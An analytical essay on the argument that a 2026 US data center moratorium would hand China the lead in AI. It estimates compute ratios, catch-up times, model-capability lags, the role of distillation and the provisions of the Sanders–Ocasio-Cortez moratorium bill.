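# The US–China race objection to opposing American AI data centers

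## The objection, the reply and what each assumes

An AI data center is a building full of specialized computer chips, with the power and cooling they need. Companies use it to train AI models (adjusting a model's internal numbers over vast amounts of data until its output improves) and then run them for users. In 2026, a movement against new American data centers grew from town meetings into a bill in Congress for a national moratorium, a temporary legal halt to construction. The main security argument against a moratorium is the race objection, which holds that if the United States stops building, China will catch up, or the same data centers will go up in countries with authoritarian governments.

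Whether the objection is sound matters especially to people who want AI development to slow down because they fear advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. If a halt only changed who builds the most dangerous systems, or in which country, these people could face the same danger with less say over it.

### Compute and the local campaigns

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 Nvidia chips by December 2025, with more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity. The largest planned sites will draw several gigawatts, and a typical nuclear power plant produces one gigawatt.

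Researchers call this processing power "compute". Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe it as crucial to developing and deploying AI, and developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, need the most of it. Talent and data matter too, but Phillips-Robins and his co-authors explain that governments turn to compute first because chips are physical objects that officials can locate and track, and because a handful of firms dominate their supply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient for frontier models. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate, said that access to chips and chip-making tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that view, but people who want to slow AI by stopping construction rely on the same belief,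 since stopping it would achieve little if compute did not matter.

The residents who started the campaigns had other reasons. Loudoun County, Virginia, has 200 data centers and 100 more in development. The Washington Times (2026) reported that people in one neighborhood there complained of a constant hum, which a local news outlet measured at 90 decibels. Others in the county are protesting against new high-voltage lines, and residents of nearby Warrenton voted out their town council in 2024 after it backed an Amazon project. Elsewhere the complaints are about electricity bills and water. When the environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium in October 2025, the idea was mostly dismissed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but other groups signed on within months. On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced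 a bill for a national moratorium. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, 2026) counts more than 100 local moratoriums already in force and presents the national one as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity".

Few of the local complaints concern human extinction. People who worry about catastrophe consider joining the campaigns anyway, because the campaigns win. A county board can refuse a permit, whereas almost nobody outside the companies can stop a training run. A construction ban is also easy to explain and enforce. Some supporters add that data centers are so large and use so much power that foreign inspectors could check on them, so construction limits could become the basis for an international agreement.

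The alliance is vulnerable because its members don't all benefit when a developer moves to another county. The move satisfies a resident who objects to the noise, but it doesn't help someone who fears the model that the chips will train, and it may leave that person worse off if the new host has weaker laws.

### The premises of the objection

The race objection needs four premises:

1. The restriction reduces American compute.
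2. Compute determines who leads in frontier AI.
3. China does not slow down in response, or the blocked building relocates to another country.
4. AI led from China, or hosted by an authoritarian state, is more dangerous than AI that the United States leads and hosts.

The "or" in the third premise joins two different arguments.

In the rivalry version, American capacity grows more slowly while Chinese capacity grows at its own pace, so the gap narrows even though no data center relocates. The economist Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift*, concedes that the United States is well ahead but argues that the stock of capacity matters less than the rate at which a country adds to it. In his account, China is held back by a shortage of advanced chips, because American export controls restrict their sale, while the United States is held back by power supply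 and politics. A moratorium would tighten the American constraint while the Chinese one loosened with time. He adds that China can finish a 100-megawatt facility in under twelve months, against about 24 in the United States. That comparison supports his case less than it seems to, since by his own account China is short of chips and can already build quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues likewise find that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly produce. A halt in Ohio would give Chinese chipmakers time but add no chips to China's supply, so the strength of the rivalry version depends on how long the halt lasts and how quickly those chipmakers improve.

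In the relocation version, the capital and the chips go abroad. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that permitting rules threaten to limit American construction while nondemocratic countries with money, energy and flexible regulation seek their own frontier-scale data centers. The Carnegie paper estimates the incentive to relocate with a financial model that compares a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries, not including China. In the model, a one-year delay costs the American site about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, and drops the United States from second place to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The researchers call their conclusions tentative, and a site of that size is too small for frontier training. Even at face value, the ranking supports only part of the relocation version. The Emirates rank first even without the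 delay, and the three countries that the delay puts ahead of the United States are all democracies, so a blocked project could end up in Finland or Abu Dhabi.

The two versions of the objection also weaken each other. If an American company moves a project to the Gulf, it still owns the chips, and China gains little ground on it. If the project is cancelled, nothing goes to an authoritarian host. An objector can fear relocation for some projects and cancellation for others, but can't count the same project's megawatts as lost in both ways.

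To support the fourth premise, Phillips-Robins and his co-authors point to the secrecy, suppressed dissent and reluctance to report bad news that led to Chernobyl, and expect the same habits to make AI accidents more likely. They cite Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist prominent in debates about AI risk, who holds that authoritarian regimes are "more likely to make unsafe decisions regarding powerful AI systems". They also argue that AI could free such regimes from their dependence on skilled workers and soldiers who might one day resist. These arguments apply most directly to AI that an authoritarian government develops for itself. They apply less directly to an American company's data center abroad, where the host government can tax the company, regulate it and demand local partners, but does not automatically control the models trained there.

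### Who makes it

Politicians mostly use the rivalry version. "A data center moratorium simply means China is going to move quicker," Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said in remarks reported by the Latin Times. He also called the idea "idiocy". Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, wrote that the country could have guardrails "without handing the win on AI to China" and that "A moratorium is China First". Interior Secretary Doug Burgum spoke of "a complete capitulation", according to The Washington Times. In Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed renaming the bill the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act". House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that no moratorium was possible without losing the competitive edge to China, according to a Reuters report cited in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no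 moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026). These remarks all state the conclusion without estimating how much compute the US would lose under a moratorium or how soon China could benefit.

One writer who shares the fear of catastrophe made a more detailed case against a moratorium in March 2026, just after Sanders announced his plan. The writer agreed that the dangers were "very serious" but expected even a full year's freeze to delay frontier AI by only a few months. The writer argued that a moratorium in one country would not slow China, and that if powerful AI was coming anyway, it should come from labs with alignment researchers (specialists in making AI systems do what people intend) in "a country with a free press, accountable to its citizens". The writer preferred a treaty with international monitoring. But if a year without construction delays American models by only a few months,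 it also shortens the American lead by only a few months. The estimate therefore weakens the race objection as well as the case for a moratorium.

Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, put the relocation version of the objection to the same audience about a week after the bill appeared. In *Press Play To Continue*, he writes that a pause in the United States alone would lead compute, capital and talent to regroup "outside of democratic jurisdiction". The industry would have learned from being stopped once, and voters and legislators would have lost most of their means of influencing it. He thinks that a treaty could in principle prevent this, but that a single country that refused to join could become the industry's new home, and that politicians facing an election would pass the domestic ban first and leave the treaty until later.

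Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who says she shares many of Sanders's concerns, reaches a similar conclusion in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. She cites Singapore, which paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022, while Microsoft, Google and Amazon went on to commit billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. This precedent shows that companies will build elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of a pause in the United States, which hosts about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI compute and controls the export of the chips.

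Someone can accept the fourth premise without opposing every slowdown. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith supports serious effort toward the ability to slow down, but he lists "ceding competitive ground to authoritarian regimes unwisely" among his main worries about such efforts. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, and he discusses restraint in general, not data centers. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down in a September 2026 essay, where he also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger".

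### The reply

Advocates of a pause, most of whom want one that binds China too, answer with three claims:

1. The American lead is large enough to spend.
2. The race is itself the main danger.
3. American restraint makes an offer of mutual limits credible.

People who make the claim about the lead accept that China will keep going and that a Chinese lead would be bad. They dispute the second premise, that compute determines who leads, because they don't think a temporary loss of compute is enough to change the leader. Carlsmith uses the term "burning a lead" for this kind of restraint, where a country far enough ahead slows down unilaterally and uses the time for safety work without falling behind. He notes that the country can do this only for as long as its lead lasts.

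The blogger Scott Alexander makes a related case in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He finds that safety work affects the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a critique, summarizes his grounds as follows: America has about ten times as much compute as China, and safety rules add at most 1 to 2 percent to training costs. Only the compute advantage applies to a moratorium, which would cost far more than 2 percent. Lacalle's distinction between stock and rate of growth is an answer to the compute argument, though at any plausible rate a rival would take a long time to match a stock ten times larger than its own.

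The claim that the race is the main danger goes against the fourth premise. If nobody yet knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, it may matter little which government has the first one. The sponsors of the federal bill make this argument when they promise to stop a race to be the first to "build an AI that destroys the planet". A lead can also endanger the country that holds it. *Please don't win the AI race* imagines the positions reversed, with China about six months ahead and silent about its plans, and Congress beginning to see that the United States might win a war now but could soon be unable to. Chinese leaders could reason the same way about an American lead. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors accept part of this argument, since they say that a tight race pushes democracies to cut corners on safety, but their remedy is a wider democratic lead.

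How the danger of racing compares with the danger of losing depends on values as well as probabilities. Carlsmith offers a simple model with invented numbers, in which the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If both go slowly and the world survives, the outcome is a compromise between the two sides. In this model, rushing is the better choice if the rival rushes, but if the rival holds back, rushing alone adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and holding back may be better.

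In the model, the disagreement depends on how much a Chinese-led world is worth. Let extinction count as 0, an American-led world as 1 and a Chinese-led world as *c*, and suppose the compromise is worth the average of the last two. Racing after China has stopped is then worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Slowing together is worth 0.9 × (1 + *c*)/2, which is larger whenever *c* exceeds about 0.11. On these numbers, someone should race even after China has stopped if they think a Chinese-led world is almost as bad as extinction, but not if they think it is worth a fifth as much as an American-led one.

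The claim about credibility concerns the third premise, that China does not slow down. Carlsmith describes what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to race if the other races. Each side's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that a country that assumes its rival will race can cause it to do so, while a credible sign of willingness to cooperate makes cooperation more likely. Sanders says that the Chinese are also worried about AI and that the two governments should negotiate joint limits.

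Opponents doubt that a country gains influence by holding back. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argues that rules tend to "follow power, not precede it", and Leicht thinks Washington lacks the leverage over China to push through a new international institution quickly. Carlsmith himself warns that the logic fails if one government does not believe in the danger, because that government will race regardless. The reply also has an internal difficulty, because the more comfortable the American lead is, the less the United States gives up by pausing, and the less a pause shows good faith.

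All three claims are replies to the rivalry version of the objection. To answer the relocation version, supporters of a moratorium need a way to keep the chips from leaving the country, which is why the federal bill pairs its construction freeze with a ban on exporting AI computing equipment to countries without comparable safeguards.

### The denial that there is one race

Some opponents of data centers deny that the US and China are in an AI race. Food & Water Watch's *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026) argues that American companies are chasing artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, while Chinese developers concentrate on robots and products with built-in AI. It argues that competitors with "different finish lines" are not in a race, and that the Chinese approach needs less computing power. On this view, the second premise fails because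 there is no single contest for compute to decide. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of a race to technology executives who benefit from it. One of them, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

The executives' motives are a reason to check their claims, but do not show them to be false. The argument from different goals has a larger problem, because Food & Water Watch itself says that China develops large language models almost as quickly as American companies do, and that the latest Chinese model outperforms leading American ones. If so, China can reach dangerous capabilities without making them its priority. A more modest version of the argument, which Alexander also uses, survives this problem. In this version, China follows American advances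 quickly and concentrates on applications. If Chinese laboratories depend on those advances to guide their own work, slower progress at the American frontier would slow them too, and the third premise would be partly wrong even without an agreement.

A one-year national freeze tests whether compute determines the US lead over China and whether that lead is large enough for the US to give some of it up. The federal bill tests whether a ban on chip exports can keep data centers from moving abroad. The pauses in New York and Texas test whether a restriction reduces American compute at all, and the Gulf campuses test whether an authoritarian host makes AI more dangerous. Nuclear and biological arms control tests whether rivals respond to restraint by restraining themselves. The pause advocates' proposals test whether mutual limits are a workable way out of the race, and the events of 2026 test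 whether China refuses to slow down.

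## What a one-year national freeze would do to the American lead

Suppose that no new AI chip enters service in the United States for twelve months. Existing data centers keep running, AI labs keep their staff, and China continues to build. A real construction ban would take effect more gradually, so this freeze favors the rivalry version of the race objection. Whether China could catch up in one year depends on how much compute each country has, how fast China's supply grows, and how closely model quality tracks compute.

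### How much compute each country has

In his November 2026 column, carried by the website Freedom Bunker, Lacalle writes that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. He puts the American share of new compute at 78 percent for the first half of 2026.

The 72 and 10 percent come from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI chips, data centers and models. Epoch AI used customs records and domestic chip production figures to estimate where the chips went, and both shares count the chips that China makes itself. The 78 percent appears in an investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which credits it to the same Epoch data. According to the newsletter, the United States received 60 to 63 percent of each year's new compute from 2022 to 2024 and about 72 percent in 2025, so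 its share was already rising without any change in policy. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, but they were weaker and made up less than 10 percent of the computing power.

Dividing 72 by 10 gives a ratio of 7.2 to 1. This ratio counts only the chips each country has acquired since 2022, but it fairly approximates the ratio of all the chips they have now, because the world's supply has grown so fast that older chips add little.

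Other estimates give China more. Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The world had about 20 million of these units in early 2026, and Epoch's shares imply roughly 14.4 million in the United States and 2 million in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives China about 2.8 million, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Two analysts reached almost the same number independently, one by counting the chips that China had bought, smuggled, made or rented, and the other by working backward from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. But ChinaTalk claims only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten. If the United States has 14.4 million units, it has about 5 times as much compute as China by ChinaTalk's estimate, and 3 to 8 times as much across its range. The estimate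 includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and an American freeze would not stop that capacity from growing.

An older count of large computing clusters also gives an American lead of about 5 to 1. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance and China had 15 percent. Researchers at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch's cluster data, warn that the Chinese figures are lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

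Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure is close to the share located in the United States, but it includes chips the companies keep abroad, where an American freeze would not stop them from expanding.

### How long China would need to catch up

Let the American stock be *R* times the Chinese stock. During the freeze the American stock stays the same, while the Chinese stock multiplies by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years China has *g*^*t* times what it started with, and it draws level when *g*^*t* equals *R*. Solving for *t* gives:

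*t* = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For *g*, Lacalle cites China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which reports that national "intelligent computing capacity" rose 146 percent in a year, so *g* = 2.46. With *R* = 7.2, the formula gives 1.97 / 0.90, or about 2.2 years. After one frozen year, the ratio falls from 7.2 to 7.2 / 2.46, or about 2.9, so the United States would still have almost three times as much compute as China.

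The table varies both inputs. Each cell gives the number of years China would need to reach today's American stock, then the ratio that would remain after a one-year freeze.

| Starting ratio | China grows 1.5× a year | 2× a year | 2.46× a year | 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 years; 2.0 | 1.6 years; 1.5 | 1.2 years; 1.2 | 1.0 year; 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 years; 3.3 | 2.3 years; 2.5 | 1.8 years; 2.0 | 1.5 years; 1.7 |
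| 7.2 | 4.9 years; 4.8 | 2.8 years; 3.6 | 2.2 years; 2.9 | 1.8 years; 2.4 |

China catches up within the year only in the table's top right corner, which combines the upper end of ChinaTalk's range with growth faster than the official figure. But a two-year freeze would put China ahead at a ratio of 5 and the official growth rate.

The loss from the freeze is larger when compared with a normal year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth of computing capacity at 2.6 times in the year to late 2026. If American capacity grew at that rate and Chinese capacity grew 2.46 times, the United States would have about 7.6 times China's compute after a normal year, compared with 2.9 times after a freeze. If both countries then returned to their old growth rates, the ratio would stay near 3, and the United States could regain its earlier lead only by building faster than before. Stockpiling chips during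 the freeze might help companies do some of this, since a halt in American data centers wouldn't stop the factories in Taiwan. Companies might also send the chips to data centers abroad, in which case they would lose less compute than the formula assumes.

The official growth rate and Epoch's stock figure may not measure the same thing. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports a Chinese target for national capacity of 300 exaflops in 2025, counted in 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch's H100-equivalents use 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but faster, and AI work increasingly relies on it. A new chip can improve a lot on one measure and little on the other. Official capacity may also include equipment that is idle or not used for large AI models. The figure of 2.2 years combines these two kinds of statistics, so it is illustrative and could be too high or too low.

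Spending figures provide a rough check on the official growth rate. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies will invest about $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts about $102 billion, a ratio of 7.5, which is very close to Epoch's. Heffernan puts the growth of this spending above 80 percent a year in China and at about 76 percent in the United States. If 76 percent more money goes with 2.6 times the compute, each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much as a year earlier. With the same improvement, 80 percent more money in China would buy about 2.7 times the compute. Chinese buyers probably do worse because they can't freely buy the best chips, but the check suggests that the official growth rate is at least possible.

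Comparing the two countries' computing power in H100-equivalents may understate China's ability to serve users and overstate its ability to train models. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has a low rating in H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running finished models because of its high memory bandwidth. For training, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them.

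### Whether buildings and electricity set China's pace

Opponents of a moratorium often describe China's growth in terms of construction and power. Lacalle expects Chinese data center capacity to rise from 32 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 40 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and above 60 by 2030. That is 25 percent growth in the first year and about 11 percent a year afterwards, far below the 146 percent he gives for computing capacity. Both can be true because the gigawatts cover data centers of every kind and newer chips do more work with the same power. Data center construction is therefore a poor guide to how much AI compute China is adding.

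China has plenty of electricity. According to Lacalle, it added 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity and 78 gigawatts of coal capacity in 2025, and its total generating capacity reached 3,890 gigawatts. The coal plants added that year could in principle power every data center he expects China to have in 2030. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also lists energy among China's strengths, but describes the country's deficit in computing power as "large and growing".

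At least one important site has taken longer to build than the under-twelve-month figure suggests. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to track a campus in Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, twenty months later. Another building was complete by February 2025 except for some cooling towers, but Epoch's analysts saw no sign of full operation until May 2026. On average, buildings at the site have taken about two years from the start of shell construction to roughly full use. That is about as long as Lacalle allows for an American facility, so Horinger has no obvious advantage in speed. The campus holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee.

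Some of China's data center space is empty. Critics of East Data, West Computing, a government program that encourages companies to put data centers in the west of the country, point to idle facilities there. Epoch uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent for server racks in the Horinger New Area, the district around Huawei's campus, which means almost a quarter are empty. This is one district, and any fast-growing district will have some vacant space, but a country short of buildings would be unlikely to leave so many racks unused.

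Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, which suggests that chips are the tighter limit. An American freeze would not give China more chips, so it would not raise *g*. A sudden increase in China's access to chips would raise *g*, and China could install some of those chips in the empty racks without waiting for new construction.

### How a compute lead becomes a lead in models

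Chinese models are much closer in capability to American ones than the sevenfold American advantage in compute might suggest. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into its Capabilities Index, and every frontier model on that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have reached the same level an average of seven months later, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

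Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the model's internal numbers so that anyone can run it. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in July 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The real gaps may be somewhat larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) warns that some developers tune their models to well-known tests, and that these models do less well on other work.

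By the formula, China would take 2.2 years to match the American stock of chips, yet it takes only about seven months to match an American model. This is partly because developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tries to measure how fast this happens. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favors an international halt to the most advanced AI.) The paper compares the training compute of many models with their test scores and finds that the compute needed to reach a fixed level fell by a factor of 16 a year under one averaging method and about 60 under another.

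This rate can be used to convert a compute ratio into a lead in months. If the compute needed for a given model falls by a factor *a* each year, a country with *R* times less compute can train that model ln(*R*) / ln(*a*) years after the leader. For *R* = 7.2, the lag is about 8.5 months when *a* is 16 and 5.8 months when *a* is 60. The gap that Epoch measured, seven months, lies between them. After a one-year freeze, *R* falls to 2.9 and the lags fall to 4.6 and 3.1 months, respectively. The freeze would therefore shorten the American lead in models by roughly three to four months.

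The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, converted the compute advantage into months differently. According to Heffernan, it calculated that an American advantage of about 16 times in training compute should be worth a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese developers recover about half of this by learning from the outputs of American models, which leaves about 6.5 months. Applying the same one-year freeze to these numbers cuts the compute advantage from 16 times to 6.5 times. The lead then falls from 13 months to about 9 without such learning, and from 6.5 months to a little over 4 with it, a loss of about two months.

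A year without new American capacity would use up between a third and a half of the American lead in models. A one-year freeze would therefore not hand China the lead, but the loss would be large, even if supporters of the freeze might describe the margin as comfortable. A second year would use up most of what was left.

These conversions rest on smooth averages and could prove too optimistic. Epoch's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that companies with more compute can run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research. Its author judged in April 2026 that the gains were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. If AI systems come to do most of the research, the country with more compute would improve its algorithms faster as well as train larger models. Losing compute would then shorten the American lead by more months than either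 calculation shows.

### Whether slowing the leader slows the followers

With a lead of about seven months, the United States could lose most of its advantage in a delay of several months. But Chinese models may stay this close because their developers learn from American ones, in which case slower American progress would also slow China.

Developers can learn from a rival by hiring its researchers or reading what it publishes. Sometimes knowing that a method works is enough. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several other laboratories built similar models within months, some with several times less training compute.

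The method that has caused the most alarm in Washington is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Companies often do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. CNAS uses "adversarial distillation" to mean large-scale, unauthorized copying by developers in a rival country. CNAS reports that Anthropic found three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Such exchanges can supply worked solutions for a new model to imitate. Developers can also use the copied model to clean training data or grade the new model's attempts at difficult problems. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which is good evidence that the company valued access to the newest American model.

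How much the copying helps is harder to establish. Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues that this steady gap is evidence of copying because it fits a repeated cycle of copying and release better than independent invention. But the gap could have another cause. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch's author guesses that the ratio of Chinese to American compute has not changed much and that this has kept the gap stable.

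CNAS, which wants strong action against distillation, concedes that nobody can measure its effect directly. A proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, but outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and lag more on abstract puzzles. This could be because programming skill is easier to copy, or because Chinese companies concentrate on skills that customers pay for. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict access to models.

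The available estimates suggest that distillation helps Chinese laboratories a great deal, but that they don't depend on it entirely. Epoch's author tentatively concluded from past cases of distillation that the technique can reduce the compute needed by several times, but he doubts that it makes up for a tenfold disadvantage. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers half of the lead. Anthropic goes further and says Chinese laboratories are close behind because of distillation and loopholes in export controls. It believes that action on both could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the models that its rivals copy.

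If Chinese progress does depend heavily on American models, a freeze that slowed American improvement would let Chinese developers close part of the gap, but then they would slow down too. Copying lets a follower approach the leader but not pass it, because there is nothing further ahead to copy. Epoch has published the same argument about companies with little compute, which could take first place only through their own discoveries. Someone who mainly fears that anyone will build a dangerous system soon would count this outcome as a success, while someone who mainly wants the United States to stay several months ahead would count it as a loss, even though China had not overtaken.

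Dependence also gives the United States a way to protect its lead without new buildings. On the Institute for Progress's numbers, ending distillation would raise the lead from 6.5 months to 13, while a one-year freeze would shorten it by about two to four. If the United States did both, it would end the freeze with a lead of about nine months, longer than the one it started with. The underlying estimate is uncertain, and nobody has shown that companies can stop distillation while they sell access to their models. CNAS describes networks of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, in which a new account replaces each one that a company closes. Still, anyone who opposes a freeze because it would shorten the lead should care at least as much about how freely American companies offer their best models.

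### Why a construction ban would act late

The hypothetical freeze stops new chips on its first day, whereas a construction ban stops a much earlier step. A company has to obtain permits, put up the building, connect it to power, and install the chips before it can begin a training run. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that installation can take additional time after delivery, and the training run may last about three more months.

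If a ban on new starts lasted throughout 2027 but let companies finish sites already under construction, the gap in new American capacity would come in 2029, after the ban had ended. Each site takes about 24 months to build, so data centers started in 2025 and 2026 would still open in 2027 and 2028. Those planned for 2027 would start in 2028 and open in 2030 instead of 2029. A ban that also stopped work on unfinished buildings would have an effect within months. Even then, companies could replace old chips with new ones in their existing halls, as far as power and cooling allowed, unless the law forbade that too.

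The laboratories could also adjust. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that other users have most of the world's AI compute, and that Anthropic and OpenAI could raise their share quickly over the next few years. During a freeze, they could outbid other customers for existing capacity. They could also move chips from serving their own users to research, although this would reduce the revenue that pays for the chips. AI laboratories use most of their research and development compute for experiments rather than the final training of the models they release, so a laboratory could run fewer experiments and keep its largest training runs on schedule. These steps all have drawbacks and work only for a while, and none adds to the country's total compute.

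During the freeze, a laboratory could not move its training to a much larger site. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a pace that more than triples it in a year. A halt to all new capacity would stop that growth in the United States and hold back the most ambitious training runs first, even while laboratories had enough chips for everything else.

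The delay makes the effect on the lead harder to predict. According to Epoch, the compute gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years from April 2026, because export controls and the difficulty of making advanced chips hold China back. Its forecast is much less certain after that. A ban on starting new data centers in 2027 would therefore have little effect on the American lead that year, but would reduce American capacity in 2029, when China may have many more chips of its own.

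## The federal moratorium bill and its ban on chip exports

Senator Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) as S. 4214 on 25 March 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Representative Ocasio-Cortez later introduced a companion bill in the House. Section 3 would halt work on AI data centers in the United States, and Section 4 would stop American chips from going to AI data centers in almost every other country. The export ban is the sponsors' answer to the relocation version of the race objection, and it would also affect how fast China could catch up. Politicians who call the bill a gift to China mostly talk about the halt.

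### What the halt would cover

Under the U.S. Senate text, a site counts as an AI data center if a company uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the sponsors left undefined. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or equipment that delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack (a cabinet of servers). AI chips run hot and companies pack them tightly, so new AI sites usually have one or both of these features. At the Abilene site's ratio of chips to power, 20 megawatts would power about 10,000 chips. Adjoining sites with the same owner or operator count as one, so a company could not avoid the law by dividing a campus into small buildings.

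Purser objects in Asterisk that ordinary cloud data centers also fit this description, and AI made up only about a quarter of data center work in 2025. But the broad description has a practical advantage, because an inspector can measure a site's power supply and look at its cooling but can't easily tell from outside which programs the chips are running.

The threshold could also encourage companies to build many 19-megawatt sites miles apart and link them, which only the bill's vague words "at scale" would cover. Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI but spends much of his time correcting claims about data centers' environmental harm, considers it lucky that frontier models need a few gigantic campuses, because people can see where the training happens. He warns that any pressure to spread the computing across smaller buildings would make training harder to see.

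From the day the bill became law, the "construction or upgrading" of these sites could not "commence or proceed". Because of the word "proceed", companies could not spend the first two years of the moratorium finishing sites they had already started. The word "upgrading" would probably stop them from replacing old chips with new ones in existing halls, since the definition of a data center includes its server racks. American compute would therefore stop growing almost at once, much as it does in the hypothetical one-year freeze. Laboratories could still train any model they wanted on the chips they already had, because the bill does not limit training runs or model capabilities.

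### What would end it

The moratorium has no expiry date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". They would also have to prevent job displacement and share the wealth of AI companies with the public. Any data center built afterwards could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies, and it would have to create union jobs and win the approval of nearby communities.

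Only the review of products directly concerns catastrophe, but any of the other conditions could also prolong the halt. This matters because the American lead in models would probably survive a halt of one year but might not survive several years. Purser argues that tying so many problems to a single measure makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. But one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later law could end the moratorium even if none of the conditions had been met. In practice, the halt would last as long as its supporters could block such a law.

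The bill also requires the Secretary of Energy to publish a quarterly report on each AI data center, including its energy use, and allows the department to issue subpoenas and inspect sites. Most of the required information concerns water, noise, emissions and jobs. But a public record of the sites' locations and power use could also help another government check whether the United States had stopped building. The number of chips at each site would help more, but the bill does not require the reports to include it.

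### Where the freed chips would go

If Congress passed only the halt, without the export ban, chipmakers would need other buyers for the chips that would have gone to American data centers, about 78 percent of the world's new compute. If companies elsewhere bought all of them, they would get about 4.5 times as much new compute as before (100 / 22). They lack the buildings and power to install that much at once, but American cloud companies would have a strong incentive to build abroad quickly.

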